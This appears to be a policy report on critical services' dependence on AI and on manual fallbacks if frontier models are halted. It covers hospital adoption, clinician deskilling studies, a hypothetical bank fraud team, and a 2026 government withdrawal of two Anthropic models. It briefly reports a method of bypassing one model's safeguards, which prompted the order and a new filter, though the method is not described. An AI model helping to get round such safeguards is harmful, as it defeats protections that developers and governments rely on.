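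They also found that three products, DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor, made up more than 80 per cent of installations. After adjustment for size, finances and other differences, adoption was 73 per cent among hospitals with the most patients per employee and 62 per cent among those with the fewest. If the busiest hospitals bought the software because they were short of time, they would also have the least spare time to make up for losing it in a halt.

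### One record vendor

In 2024, 48.8 per cent of hospitals with Epic's system already used generative AI in their records, compared with 15.6 per cent of those with Oracle's, one of its main rivals. For predictive AI, the shares were 90 per cent with the market leader's system and 50 per cent with any other. Epic's customers tend to be large and relatively rich, but when Richwine and colleagues adjusted for size, profit margins and membership of a hospital group, Epic's customers were still about 20 percentage points more likely to use either kind of AI in 2025.

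Epic supplies the records system for 42.3 per cent of American acute care hospitals, which have 54.9 per cent of the beds, according to Abulibdeh, Crowson and colleagues (2026) in *A problem of Epic proportion*. They call the company a monopoly but also present the arguments in its favour: hospitals choose Epic after long evaluations, many are satisfied with it, and a single system spares them from connecting several.

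The vendor affects how much a hospital depends on AI because it can add AI to software that staff already have open all day, so the hospital can start using a language model without looking for a new supplier. In February 2026 Epic released its own note-taking tool, AI Charting, and claimed that clinicians were using its automatic summaries of patients' records more than 16 million times a month, nearly three times as often as in November. Pennic (2026), in *HIMSS26*, reported that, by Epic's count, more than 85 per cent of its customers now use its AI tools.

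An Epic spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare that the company works with Microsoft on AI Charting and uses "a variety of different models" through Microsoft's Azure cloud (*Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*). A hospital that reports a tool "from our record vendor" may therefore depend on Epic, Microsoft and a model developer whose name it doesn't know.

If that developer withdrew one model, this arrangement could help, because Epic could test a replacement once and move all its customers to it, probably much faster than hundreds of hospitals could each find their own. But if Azure failed, or if governments shut down every hosted model, these hospitals would all lose the same features at once. Many would lose their backup too. DAX Copilot, one of the three leading independent products, belongs to Microsoft, so a hospital that kept it in case Epic's tool failed might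 lose both in one outage.

Some of Epic's AI may be less exposed to a halt in frontier models, because Epic trained it and an outside developer could not withdraw it. According to *What Epic is signaling for 2026*, in Becker's Hospital Review, the company has trained a family of models called Curiosity on medical events from millions of patients' records and plans to open them to researchers.

A hospital unhappy with its vendor's preparations can't do much about it quickly. Abulibdeh and colleagues estimate that leaving Epic would cost a large hospital group hundreds of millions of dollars, and sometimes more than a billion. Staff interviewed for *From “Local Control” to “Dependency”*, a 2023 study of hospitals that had moved to a single vendor's system, complained that they could no longer make changes themselves, including safety changes. *When is AI “just another innovation”?*, a 2026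 analysis, points out that hospitals depend on vendors for many technologies, but that with AI the vendor's updates may also change how the tool behaves.

Losing the record system would be far worse for hospitals than losing the AI in it. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed hospital computers and cut off access to records, whereas a halt to frontier models would leave the record system running.

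### What the questionnaires leave out

The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) contains seven numbered questions on AI. Hospitals report which types of AI they use inside and outside their health record system, what they use them for, and whether the AI for each use comes from that system's vendor or another source. They also report who developed the tools, how much they know about how the tools were developed and tested, what share of the tools they have evaluated on their own patients, and who is accountable for the evaluation.

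The AHA asks nothing about what happens when a tool is unavailable, such as how long a department could work without it, whether staff have practised doing so, or whether the vendor must give notice before withdrawing it. It also doesn't ask which model a product uses or whose cloud it runs in. The form's examples of generative AI are ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google Gemini and Nuance DAX Copilot, a mixture of models and products built on them, and a hospital ticks the same box for any of these.

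When asked who developed their AI, hospitals could choose the record vendor, a third party, the hospital itself, the public domain or "don't know". Among hospitals with generative AI in 2025, 85 per cent had some from a third party, 61 per cent had some from their record vendor and 29 per cent had some they had developed themselves. Richwine and colleagues think "self-developed" mostly means that a hospital has adapted a commercial model, for instance by writing instructions for it. The commercial model's developer could still switch off many of these systems, as with the banks that reported adapted models as internal.

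Another question elsewhere in the 2025 form comes closer to covering exit plans. Hospitals report whether they have ever exported records in bulk from their main system, and they can select switching to another system as a purpose. But the question covers only moving the records, so a hospital could answer yes without any plan for the AI that reads them.

This year's American Hospital Association form (2026) is better in some ways. It adds agentic AI, which it defines as AI that completes tasks autonomously, such as a scheduling agent. Hospitals that use AI in certain areas must now also state whether particular tools are in routine use rather than in a pilot, although routine use still falls short of dependence. The tools include algorithms that detect sepsis, bleeding in the head, collapsed lungs and patients likely to fall, as well as AI that writes discharge summaries or runs the billing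 system.

The AHA dropped the question about who developed the tools. Hospitals still report whether each use comes from the record vendor or "any other source", so another company's product and a hospital's own model are now counted together. The survey still doesn't ask about tools being unavailable. As with the banks, the most useful new question would be when staff last worked without each tool. Hospitals already have procedures for computer failures, so many could probably answer.

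### Lists of devices and countries

Other official sources record even less about dependence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. The list has more than a thousand entries, about three quarters of them for radiology, and gives each device's name, manufacturer and date of authorisation. It doesn't show whether any hospital uses the device. It also omits most of the software that would disappear in a halt to frontier models, because the FDA generally doesn't regulate tools for notes and billing as medical devices. The agency has said it will look for ways to mark devices that contain foundation models, which would make the list more useful for measuring dependence.

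Britain's National Health Service doesn't appear to publish an equivalent of the AHA survey. NHS England has issued guidance on note-taking tools and keeps a register of suppliers that declare they meet its standards, which shows what hospitals may buy. Hospitals probably hold better evidence. An English safety standard, DCB0160, requires organisations that install health software to log the hazards it could pose to patients, and a careful log would include the software becoming unavailable. Nobody seems to collect and compare these logs.

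The World Health Organization's European office surveyed governments for a November 2025 report, and 50 of the region's 53 countries replied. Nearly two thirds said their health systems used AI to help with diagnosis, and half said they had chatbots for patients. These figures count countries, not hospitals, so they are of very little use for estimating what a halt would disrupt.

### The first day without four common tools

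Estimating the likely effects therefore requires looking at particular tools and at how staff did the same work before. A patient-deterioration score, the first example, estimates the risk that a patient will soon need intensive care or develop sepsis. Like the sepsis alert described earlier, it usually comes from a small predictive model, so a halt to frontier models wouldn't stop it. If it failed for another reason, nurses would keep measuring pulse, blood pressure and breathing, and could add up a simpler warning score on paper, as many British wards did for years. They would still call the emergency team for a patient who looked ill.

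Hospitals might not lose much if their prediction tools stopped working. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. It missed two thirds of those who developed sepsis, while setting off alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. A ward that lost a tool this weak would mainly notice fewer alerts. Epic has since revised the model, and other prediction tools may well be better.

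Image triage also relies mostly on narrow models. A neural network trained on scans looks for one problem, such as bleeding in the brain, and moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's list. The radiologist still reads every scan. Of the hospitals that use AI to help interpret images, 73 per cent get it only from sources other than their record vendor. The software may run in the hospital or in the supplier's cloud. A supplier could withdraw it, but an order covering frontier models normally wouldn't affect it. Some researchers have built generative models that draft the whole radiology report, and these may be harder to classify.

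On the first day without the triage software, radiologists would read scans in order of arrival and by the urgency the requesting doctor had marked. This assumes that using the software had not weakened their skills. A patient with an obvious stroke would still go first. The danger is to patients with a bleed that their doctors did not suspect. If 30 scans are waiting and each takes five minutes to read, the last one waits about two and a half hours, when the software might have moved it to the front. With only two scans in the queue, losing the software would hardly matter.

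Automatic visit notes are much more exposed to a halt, because they need a language model as well as speech recognition, and the large products are hosted. Doctors would go back to typing or dictating, and some hospitals could bring in human scribes. The review *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* cites a study of several hospital groups in which doctors with AI scribes spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, and saw about one more patient every two weeks. At a clinic with 200 doctors, each seeing patients for eight hours, losing the scribe would add about 45 hours of work a day, which the clinic could absorb through overtime or slightly fewer appointments. The effect would probably vary widely, though, as doctors who use the tool for every patient would lose more time than those who rarely open it.

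The first morning of a halt could be harder than the second, because a doctor who trusts the recording may write nothing down during the visit. If the model stops before drafting the notes, she has to write them from memory or from the recordings, if the hospital can still access those. The tools are also starting to do more than write notes. Epic's prepares orders for tests and drugs from the conversation, and the company wants to make it "an active assistant in the room", as Healthcare Dive reported. A doctor used to finding the orders ready might forget to place one during a halt.

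Billing uses predictive models to estimate which patients will pay, and language models to suggest the codes that identify each patient's treatment for the insurer. Language models also write requests for prior authorisation, which is an insurer's advance agreement to pay for a treatment, and appeals when an insurer refuses. If the language models stopped, staff would read the records and choose the codes themselves, and bills would go out later. Emergency treatment doesn't wait for authorisation, so emergency patients would be unaffected on the first day. Someone whose scan or cancer drug needed approval that week might have to wait longer.

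Epic claims that hospitals using its tool write one type of appeal letter 23 per cent faster. If so, the same staff would produce only about a fifth fewer letters without it. Medical coding could be a bigger problem, because more than 200 organisations use Epic's AI to automate part of it and may employ fewer human coders as a result. A hospital that had kept its coders could catch up with some overtime, but one that had let them go would need to hire temporary staff at the same time as other hospitals in the same position.

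## Manual fallbacks and how they are lost

A hospital whose AI coding tool stops can go back to human coders only if it still employs some, and if they can still open the records and remember the codes. The clerks who used to repair payments and the engineers who used to set up grid simulations are in the same position. A manual fallback is a way for people to carry out a task without the AI system. Most organisations would probably say that they have one, but it works only if it meets five conditions:

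- a known procedure that the staff on duty can find and follow
- enough people for the volume of work that the AI handles now
- people who still have the skill
- access to the data and tools without going through the AI system
- a recent test under realistic conditions

Organisations can lose any of these without deciding to. A procedure written in 2023 may refer to a form that the bank has since abolished. Staff numbers fall because organisations often buy AI to save labour. Access is easy to overlook. In the money-laundering example, an agent gathers each customer's records for the analysts, so the bank may have closed the analysts' own accounts on the systems that hold those records. Without those accounts, even ten skilled analysts can't clear any cases.

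A team can lose skills even if nobody forgets anything. If 15 per cent of a team leaves every year, about 44 per cent of the original members remain after five years, and everyone hired since may have learned the job with the AI switched on. A test is the only reliable way to check the other four conditions, and it has to be recent because they keep changing.

### Other models, rules and reduced service

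Organisations often list fallbacks that don't require people to take over the task. The table compares these with manual fallbacks in the three kinds of halt that remove models already in use.

| Fallback | One model withdrawn | One provider's models withdrawn | All hosted frontier models shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same provider | Available | Lost | Lost, unless the order exempts it |
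| Second provider's model | Available | Available, if it has spare capacity | Lost |
| Open-weight model on the organisation's own hardware | Available | Available | Available, unless the order covers local copies |
| Fixed rules | Available | Available | Available |
| Reduced service | Available | Available | Available |
| People | Available | Available | Available |

A training pause or a freeze on releases removes none of these. Over several years, the models in the first three rows would become outdated along with the one they replace, but people can read about a new type of fraud and adapt, and a programmer can change a rule.

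Fixed rules are crude but dependable. A bank could hold every first payment to a new recipient above a certain amount, which would stop some fraud but annoy many honest customers. ERCOT's rule-based program for finding price errors is a real example. Reduced service means doing less of the task. A clinic without its note-taking software could book fewer appointments, and a bank without its chatbot could answer only calls about stolen cards. This is usually a temporary measure until another fallback is ready, because few organisations can sustain it indefinitely.

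### Open-weight models as substitutes

A local copy of an open-weight model is the only substitute in the table that could do the same work at nearly the same speed if every hosted model became unavailable. Its quality as a substitute depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the best open-weight models were roughly a year behind, and in late 2025 that they were about three months behind on average. The later estimate is now a year old, and closed models still lead.

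For a hospital or a bank, the difficulty of its own task matters more than how far open-weight models lag on average. If a tool for repairing payments worked well with a hosted model from last year, a current open-weight model can probably do the job. A security team that bought the newest model because older ones missed too many software flaws would lose much more. Only a trial on the organisation's own cases would show whether a substitute is good enough.

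The Financial Stability Board lists high-performance, lower-cost open-weight models, and new providers that specialise in them, among the notable developments in AI between its 2024 and 2025 reports. It also notes that some developers publish a model's parameters but restrict how others may use them, so a bank should check the licence before relying on such a model in an emergency.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle. The largest open-weight models have around a trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, these would fill the memory of 13 Nvidia H100 chips, without counting the memory needed to process requests. Few hospitals own that much hardware. Smaller models run on one chip, or even on a laptop like EPRI's alarm assistant, but they are further behind frontier models. Many organisations would therefore rent hardware from a cloud company, which would work only if the shutdown order didn't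 cover models running there. Organisations that waited until the shutdown to buy their own chips would be competing with each other for them.

### An invented fraud team

A hypothetical bank shows how quickly a fallback can fail for lack of people. The bank's predictive model scores every payment and raises 10,000 fraud alerts a day. A hosted language model reads the records behind each alert and closes 70 per cent of them as harmless. The bank employs 108 people to review the other 3,000. Each reviewer spends 15 minutes on an alert and works seven productive hours a day, which is enough to clear 28 alerts. The bank has decided to tolerate at most 20,000 overdue alerts.

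One morning the provider withdraws the language model. The fraud score keeps working, so 10,000 alerts still arrive every day, but people have to review them all. That would take 358 reviewers. The bank has 108, who clear 3,024 alerts a day, so the backlog grows by 6,976 a day and passes 20,000 late on the third day. By then, depending on the bank's policy, either thousands of customers are waiting for the bank to release their payments, or the bank has let the payments through and some of the money has gone to thieves.

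Overtime barely helps, because even if every reviewer works two more hours a day, the bank passes its limit on the fourth day instead of the third.

It would help much more if some alerts could wait. Suppose that 6,000 of the daily alerts are low-risk and can be left for ten working days. Reviewers can identify these using the fraud score, which comes from a predictive model that would keep working during the halt. That leaves 4,000 urgent alerts a day. The 108 reviewers would still fall behind by 976 a day, but in a halt of less than ten days, the bank would need 35 more reviewers to keep up with the urgent alerts, instead of 250 to keep up with them all.

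| After the model stops | Reviewers needed to keep up | Day on which 108 reviewers pass the limit |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts are urgent | 358 | 3rd |
| All are urgent, with two hours' overtime | 278 | 4th |
| 6,000 a day can wait ten working days | 143 for the first ten days, then 358 | 12th |

Waiting only postpones the work. On the eleventh day the first 6,000 low-risk alerts fall due, and the team again faces 10,000 a day. If the halt is likely to last for months, the bank has to hire, accept more fraud, or raise the score at which it issues an alert.

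The result also depends on the assumption that a person needs 15 minutes per alert. The language model probably closes the easier alerts, which might take a person only five minutes each. The bank would then need 191 reviewers to handle every alert, still 83 more than it has. But reviewers who haven't seen an ordinary harmless alert for two years might be slower at first.

Recovery can take far longer than the interruption. Suppose none of the alerts could wait, and 20,928 are overdue when the model returns after three days. The model closes 70 per cent of them, which leaves about 6,280 for people. But the bank has hired almost exactly as many reviewers as it needs on a normal day, so they can clear only 24 old alerts a day on top of the new ones. Catching up would take them about 260 working days at that rate, or just over a week with two hours' overtime.

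### Whether doctors lose skills by working with AI

The calculation assumes that reviewers can still do the work. The best-known evidence against such an assumption comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced this software at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

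Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients, a fall of about a fifth. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience, so such a large loss of skill in three months would be surprising.

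The doctors may not have lost skill, because this was an observational study and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so doctors may have been more rushed. The later patients were more often men, who have more adenomas, but they were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. The researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were 60 or older, and the fall in adenoma detection remained.

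Another of their results makes me-too explanations based on skill alone harder to accept.

With the software running, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, less than they had found without it a few months earlier. AI should have raised the rate if the patients and the workload had stayed the same. The doctors might have become less attentive in general, but it is at least as plausible that something other than AI had lowered detection for everyone.

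Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, an appraisal for the American College of Gastroenterology, raises further objections. The researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking for growths as they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects how many they find. It is also unclear whether the trial had randomly assigned all the later patients to examinations without AI. And the doctors' detection rate was low, at 25.7 per cent over both periods, compared with an American target of 35 per cent. Budzyń and colleagues noted that the centres with the highest initial rates fell furthest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good few months. Replying to other doctors' letters to the journal, Budzyń and colleagues said the study was meant to generate hypotheses and could not settle the matter.

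A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

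| Share of examinations with such a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. Six doctors found fewer polyps than at the start, five found more and two were unchanged, which is roughly what chance would produce.

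The trial is larger than the Polish study and followed doctors after the AI was withdrawn, but it has weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The less experienced doctors also gained up to two years of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The experienced doctors got no benefit from the software, so they may never have relied on it. Their results are also compatible with a fall from 28 to roughly 23 per cent, close to what the Polish researchers reported.

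Both findings could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. The last phase of their study lasted months, so its average could hide a bad first week. If so, the first days of a halt would be the most dangerous, and doctors would recover with practice.

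Other evidence doesn't resolve the disagreement. A Japanese study found that doctors' unaided detection rates held up after their hospital introduced AI, and an editorial on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. But the study ran for three years, long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. None of this research covers doctors who learned with AI from the start. Even the least experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial.

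### Pilots and plant operators

Aviation has a longer record of people taking over from machines. In 2014, Casner and colleagues published a study in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the study as finding that automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do. Researchers disagree about the effect on manual skills. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues cited another aviation study as evidence that too much automation had weakened them.

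If the 2014 result carries over to other work, a fraud reviewer would still know which buttons to press but might be slower to notice a problem with an account. A manager who watched the team for an hour might see nothing wrong.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem for industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Operators of an automated plant take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need the most skill, but the automation has left them with little practice. Nuclear regulators in the United States address this by requiring reactor operators to pass an operating test every year, usually in a simulator, to keep their licences.

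There is very little evidence on how modern AI affects plant operators, but cyberattacks have shown what operators can do without their usual control software. In December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations, worked the switches by hand and restored supply within hours. When ransomware hit the aluminium company Norsk Hydro in 2019, some of its plants switched to manual operation, and retired employees who remembered the older methods reportedly came back to help. The Ukrainian power companies and Norsk Hydro could all call on people who knew how to work manually, but a plant that opened with AI already installed would have no retired employees who had run it without AI.

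### What banks and hospitals have to practise

Operational resilience rules require British banks to plan for interruptions. For each important service, a bank must set an impact tolerance that includes a length of time, and it can add other limits, such as a number of overdue alerts. It must also map the people, technology and suppliers behind each service. Since March 2025, banks have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios and to test whether they can.

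The FCA suggests several kinds of scenario, including the loss of key people, of a supplier's services and of the technology behind a service. A withdrawn AI model would fit the last two, but the bank chooses its own scenarios and need not include this one. If it tests the loss of a whole data centre instead, the AI and the payment system fail together, so nobody learns whether staff could keep the payment system going without the AI.

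The FCA's recent examples of good and poor practice encourage firms to stress-test AI and keep fallbacks, but they don't fully close this gap. According to The Paypers, the regulator drew them from firms' testing during 2026 and criticised firms that launched automated services without testing them enough. Testing a model before launch shows how well it works, but a bank has to switch it off to find out how well its staff manage without it. The survey results on exit plans suggest that few banks test even the loss of a supplier.

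Hospitals practise for computer failures more often than most banks practise for the loss of a supplier, because hospital record systems go down for maintenance as well as by accident. American privacy rules require hospitals to have a plan for operating without their usual systems in an emergency. Federal safety guides for electronic records recommend paper forms, a read-only copy of patients' records and regular drills. During downtime, nurses write on paper, runners carry laboratory results, and doctors write their own notes.

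These drills exercise some of the skills that a halt would require, since a doctor with a paper form has no AI scribe. But a hospital whose record system is down often postpones operations and sends ambulances elsewhere. If only the AI stopped, patients would arrive at the normal rate, and insurers would expect the usual paperwork. A downtime plan also normally covers hours or days, so even if it works well for an afternoon, that doesn't show whether the coders could keep up for three months.

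### The joint guidance on industrial control systems

The most detailed official advice on fallbacks for AI is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the American agency CISA published with eight partner agencies on 3 December 2025. The nine agencies come from seven countries, including Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom. The advice is voluntary and covers AI in operational technology, meaning the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and traffic lights.

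CISA and its partners expect predictive models to do most of the AI work close to the equipment, while language models typically help with business tasks, sometimes using data exported from the plant. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. A halt to frontier models would pose little risk to an operator who follows this advice. The rest of the advice applies to both kinds of model but would mostly help when predictive models fail.

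The agencies ask operators to make sure every process that uses AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should also set thresholds for switching back, for instance when the AI's accuracy drops too far, and add instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI to their safety and emergency procedures. Reverting to conventional automation matters because many plants can't run by hand at full output. A water company that uses AI to adjust its pumps would normally go back to the fixed settings of its older controller and need an operator only for unusual events.

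Control equipment increasingly comes with AI built in, and some of it needs an internet connection to work. The agencies tell operators to ask vendors where the models run, whether the product can work without constant access to the vendor's cloud, and under what conditions the operator can turn the AI features off. A plant that got good answers would know before any halt which of its machines a provider could affect.

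The agencies also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. They also recommend keeping people involved in decisions, partly because this keeps them in practice.

Of the five conditions, the guidance covers procedures, skills and access to other tools fairly well. It doesn't address how many people an operator would need to run the plant without AI. Its testing advice covers whether the AI works safely before and after installation, but not drills in which staff run the plant with only the AI off.

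### Switching off only the AI

British rules and American hospital downtime plans don't require such a drill either. North American grid standards come close in one respect, because they require operators to practise running from a backup control centre every year, but the backup usually has the same software as the main one.

The clearest proposal comes from medicine. In a letter about the Polish study, published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend "deliberate AI-off practice", meaning periods of routine work or simulation with the AI disabled. They also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. They accept some loss of skill, since doctors who spend less effort spotting growths may spend more on examining the whole bowel or deciding what to do next. In their view, losing skills becomes unsafe when a hospital fails to preserve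 those people need when the AI is absent or wrong.

The Polish trial had in effect already run this kind of test by switching the software off on certain days in ordinary clinics with ordinary patients. One objection is that patients examined on those days may miss out on a benefit, but how serious that is depends on the tool. The experienced doctors in Norway found no more polyps with AI than without it, so their patients would have lost little.

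A bank could run a similar drill without building up a backlog. The invented bank could give ten reviewers a random sample of 280 alerts, one day's work, before the language model had seen them. The reviewers would use only the written procedure and their own access to the records. By evening the bank would know whether they could open everything they needed, how long an ordinary alert took them, and how often they disagreed with the model's decisions on the same alerts. If they cleared only 200, or 20 each, the bank would need 500 people instead of 358 to replace the model.

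## What model withdrawals, pauses and outages have shown

Few organisations have deliberately run such a drill, but in June 2026 the US government forced something similar on every customer of Anthropic's two newest models. It is the clearest case so far of a government order removing frontier models from use. Training pauses, accidental outages and a 2024 software failure unrelated to AI provide further evidence.

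### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government at 5:21 pm Washington time that Friday. According to National Law Review, this was the first known US use of export controls against a specific frontier model on national security grounds. The directive barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government was responding to a reported method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic considered the bypass minor.

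American customers also lost access to the models, even though they could still legally use them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Customers got almost no notice. Anthropic itself had 90 minutes to comply with the directive, a source told Fortune, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces a notice that was on Anthropic's status page at 00:50 UTC, about three and a half hours after the directive arrived. Buying the models through a cloud company did not protect customers. Amazon told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access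 for all users in all regions, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, which the company described as operating and defending critical infrastructure. These numbered more than 100 and included major companies and government agencies, according to a Semafor report cited in ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026). The government lifted the controls completely on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July, and Anthropic promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible.

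The restored Fable 5 was slightly different from the earlier version. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, and the user is told. Companies that had checked their tools with Fable 5 in June therefore had good reason to check them again in July. On most subscription plans, customers could use up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they needed usage credits. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to its most capable new models, quick warnings about serious misuse, and computing power for testing.

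The early return of Mythos 5 shows that a government can exempt critical infrastructure from a withdrawal. But the exemption took two weeks, and the hypothetical bank's fraud team would have passed its limit on the third day. A planned halt would need its exemptions ready beforehand.

### Effects on banks, hospitals and utilities

No bank, hospital or utility appears to have reported publicly that the withdrawal caused an essential service to fail. The best-documented effects were on security work. More than a hundred executives from technology and cybersecurity companies asked the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). They wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said companies had been using Mythos to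 find vulnerabilities and test their defences, and that the halt would cut this work short. These harms were lost opportunities to improve security, and they don't show that existing defences stopped working.

Some early testers could keep using an older version. Anthropic had given about 200 organisations a preview of Mythos, and two of them, the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos and the network company Cisco, confirmed that they still had it (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access. Security experts responded by telling operators of industrial control systems that they didn't need Mythos, according to BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026).

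Claims about hospitals and banks are harder to assess. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals in Britain were using Fable 5 when it went offline, but IBTimes UK names no hospital and gives no example of how staff used it. Hospitals usually take a long time to check new software, so it is unlikely that many were using a three-day-old model in patient care, though some employees may well have tried it for office work.

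In India, the head of the cybersecurity company 63SATS said that losing the models forced businesses back to older testing tools and manual code review, increasing the time needed to fix a vulnerability from hours to weeks. Business Standard's *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* quotes him as saying that banks and fintech companies "were actively designing" automated testing around the models. If they were still designing these systems, the loss disrupted their plans more than any working service. He gave no measurements, and his company sells cybersecurity.

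JPMorgan Chase cut off its Hong Kong staff from Anthropic's models, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, which describes this as part of a wider move by American companies towards strict geographical rules. The bank seems to have made the decision itself, so it presumably expected the Hong Kong office to cope without the models.

The lack of reported failures is only mildly reassuring, because few withdrawals would be easier for customers to absorb. Fable 5 had been out for three days, so most customers could go back to whatever they had used before. The order arrived on a Friday evening, which gave office workers a weekend to adjust. Opus 4.8 was available from the same company under the same contract. Of the kinds of halt described earlier, this was the loss of one model, rather than of a provider or every hosted frontier model. Even after three days, companies whose software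 automatically adopts the newest model could have been caught unprepared, according to National Law Review.

The case is much better evidence about how a halt works. A developer can withdraw a model from customers worldwide within hours, including customers of other companies' clouds. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but the company complied the same evening. That figure is the number of people who could use Fable 5. If a similar number had needed it for something urgent, the eighteen-day suspension would have been very hard to sustain.

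Official notices understated the interruption. Anthropic's and Amazon's notices both carried the rating "minor". Netlify, a web hosting company that passes customers' requests on to AI models, reported on 13 June that requests to Fable 5 were failing and closed the incident two days later, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). Fable 5 stayed off for another two weeks. Anyone compiling a history of withdrawals from such notices could easily record this one as a minor two-day fault.

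### Switching to another model

A few practitioners described what they learned about their own backups. In *Fable 5 Went Dark Friday Night*, Kondratiuk, a software practitioner, writes that on the Saturday after the order he ran his most important AI process on another company's model for the first time. The process turns a product specification into a list of engineering tasks. He seems to have done this as a precaution, and doesn't say that the process had been running on Fable 5.

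Kondratiuk's instructions had worked well with the first model but produced vague, unstructured answers from the second. Rewriting them took about twenty minutes. A more serious problem arose in a step where the model had to call a tool, a separate function that fetched live data. The second model called tools in a different format, so the call did nothing and the model used old data instead. There was no error message and the result looked plausible, so Kondratiuk noticed only because he was looking for faults.

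This is one person's account of one test, so it can't show how often replacements fail like this. But it illustrates why a second provider is not the same as a tested substitute. If the bank's payment-repair tool silently stopped looking up current account details, clerks might approve wrong corrections for days before anyone traced the complaints to it, so a crash would be safer.

A replacement model from the same company can also fail. The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) reported that several other Claude models began producing errors on 23 June, while Fable 5 was still off. Customers who had switched to those models could have had trouble with their replacement less than two weeks after losing the original.

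### The training pauses

Customers don't appear to have lost access to any released model during the training pauses of 2026. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the July attack on Hugging Face. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, along with outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. OpenAI began releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September.

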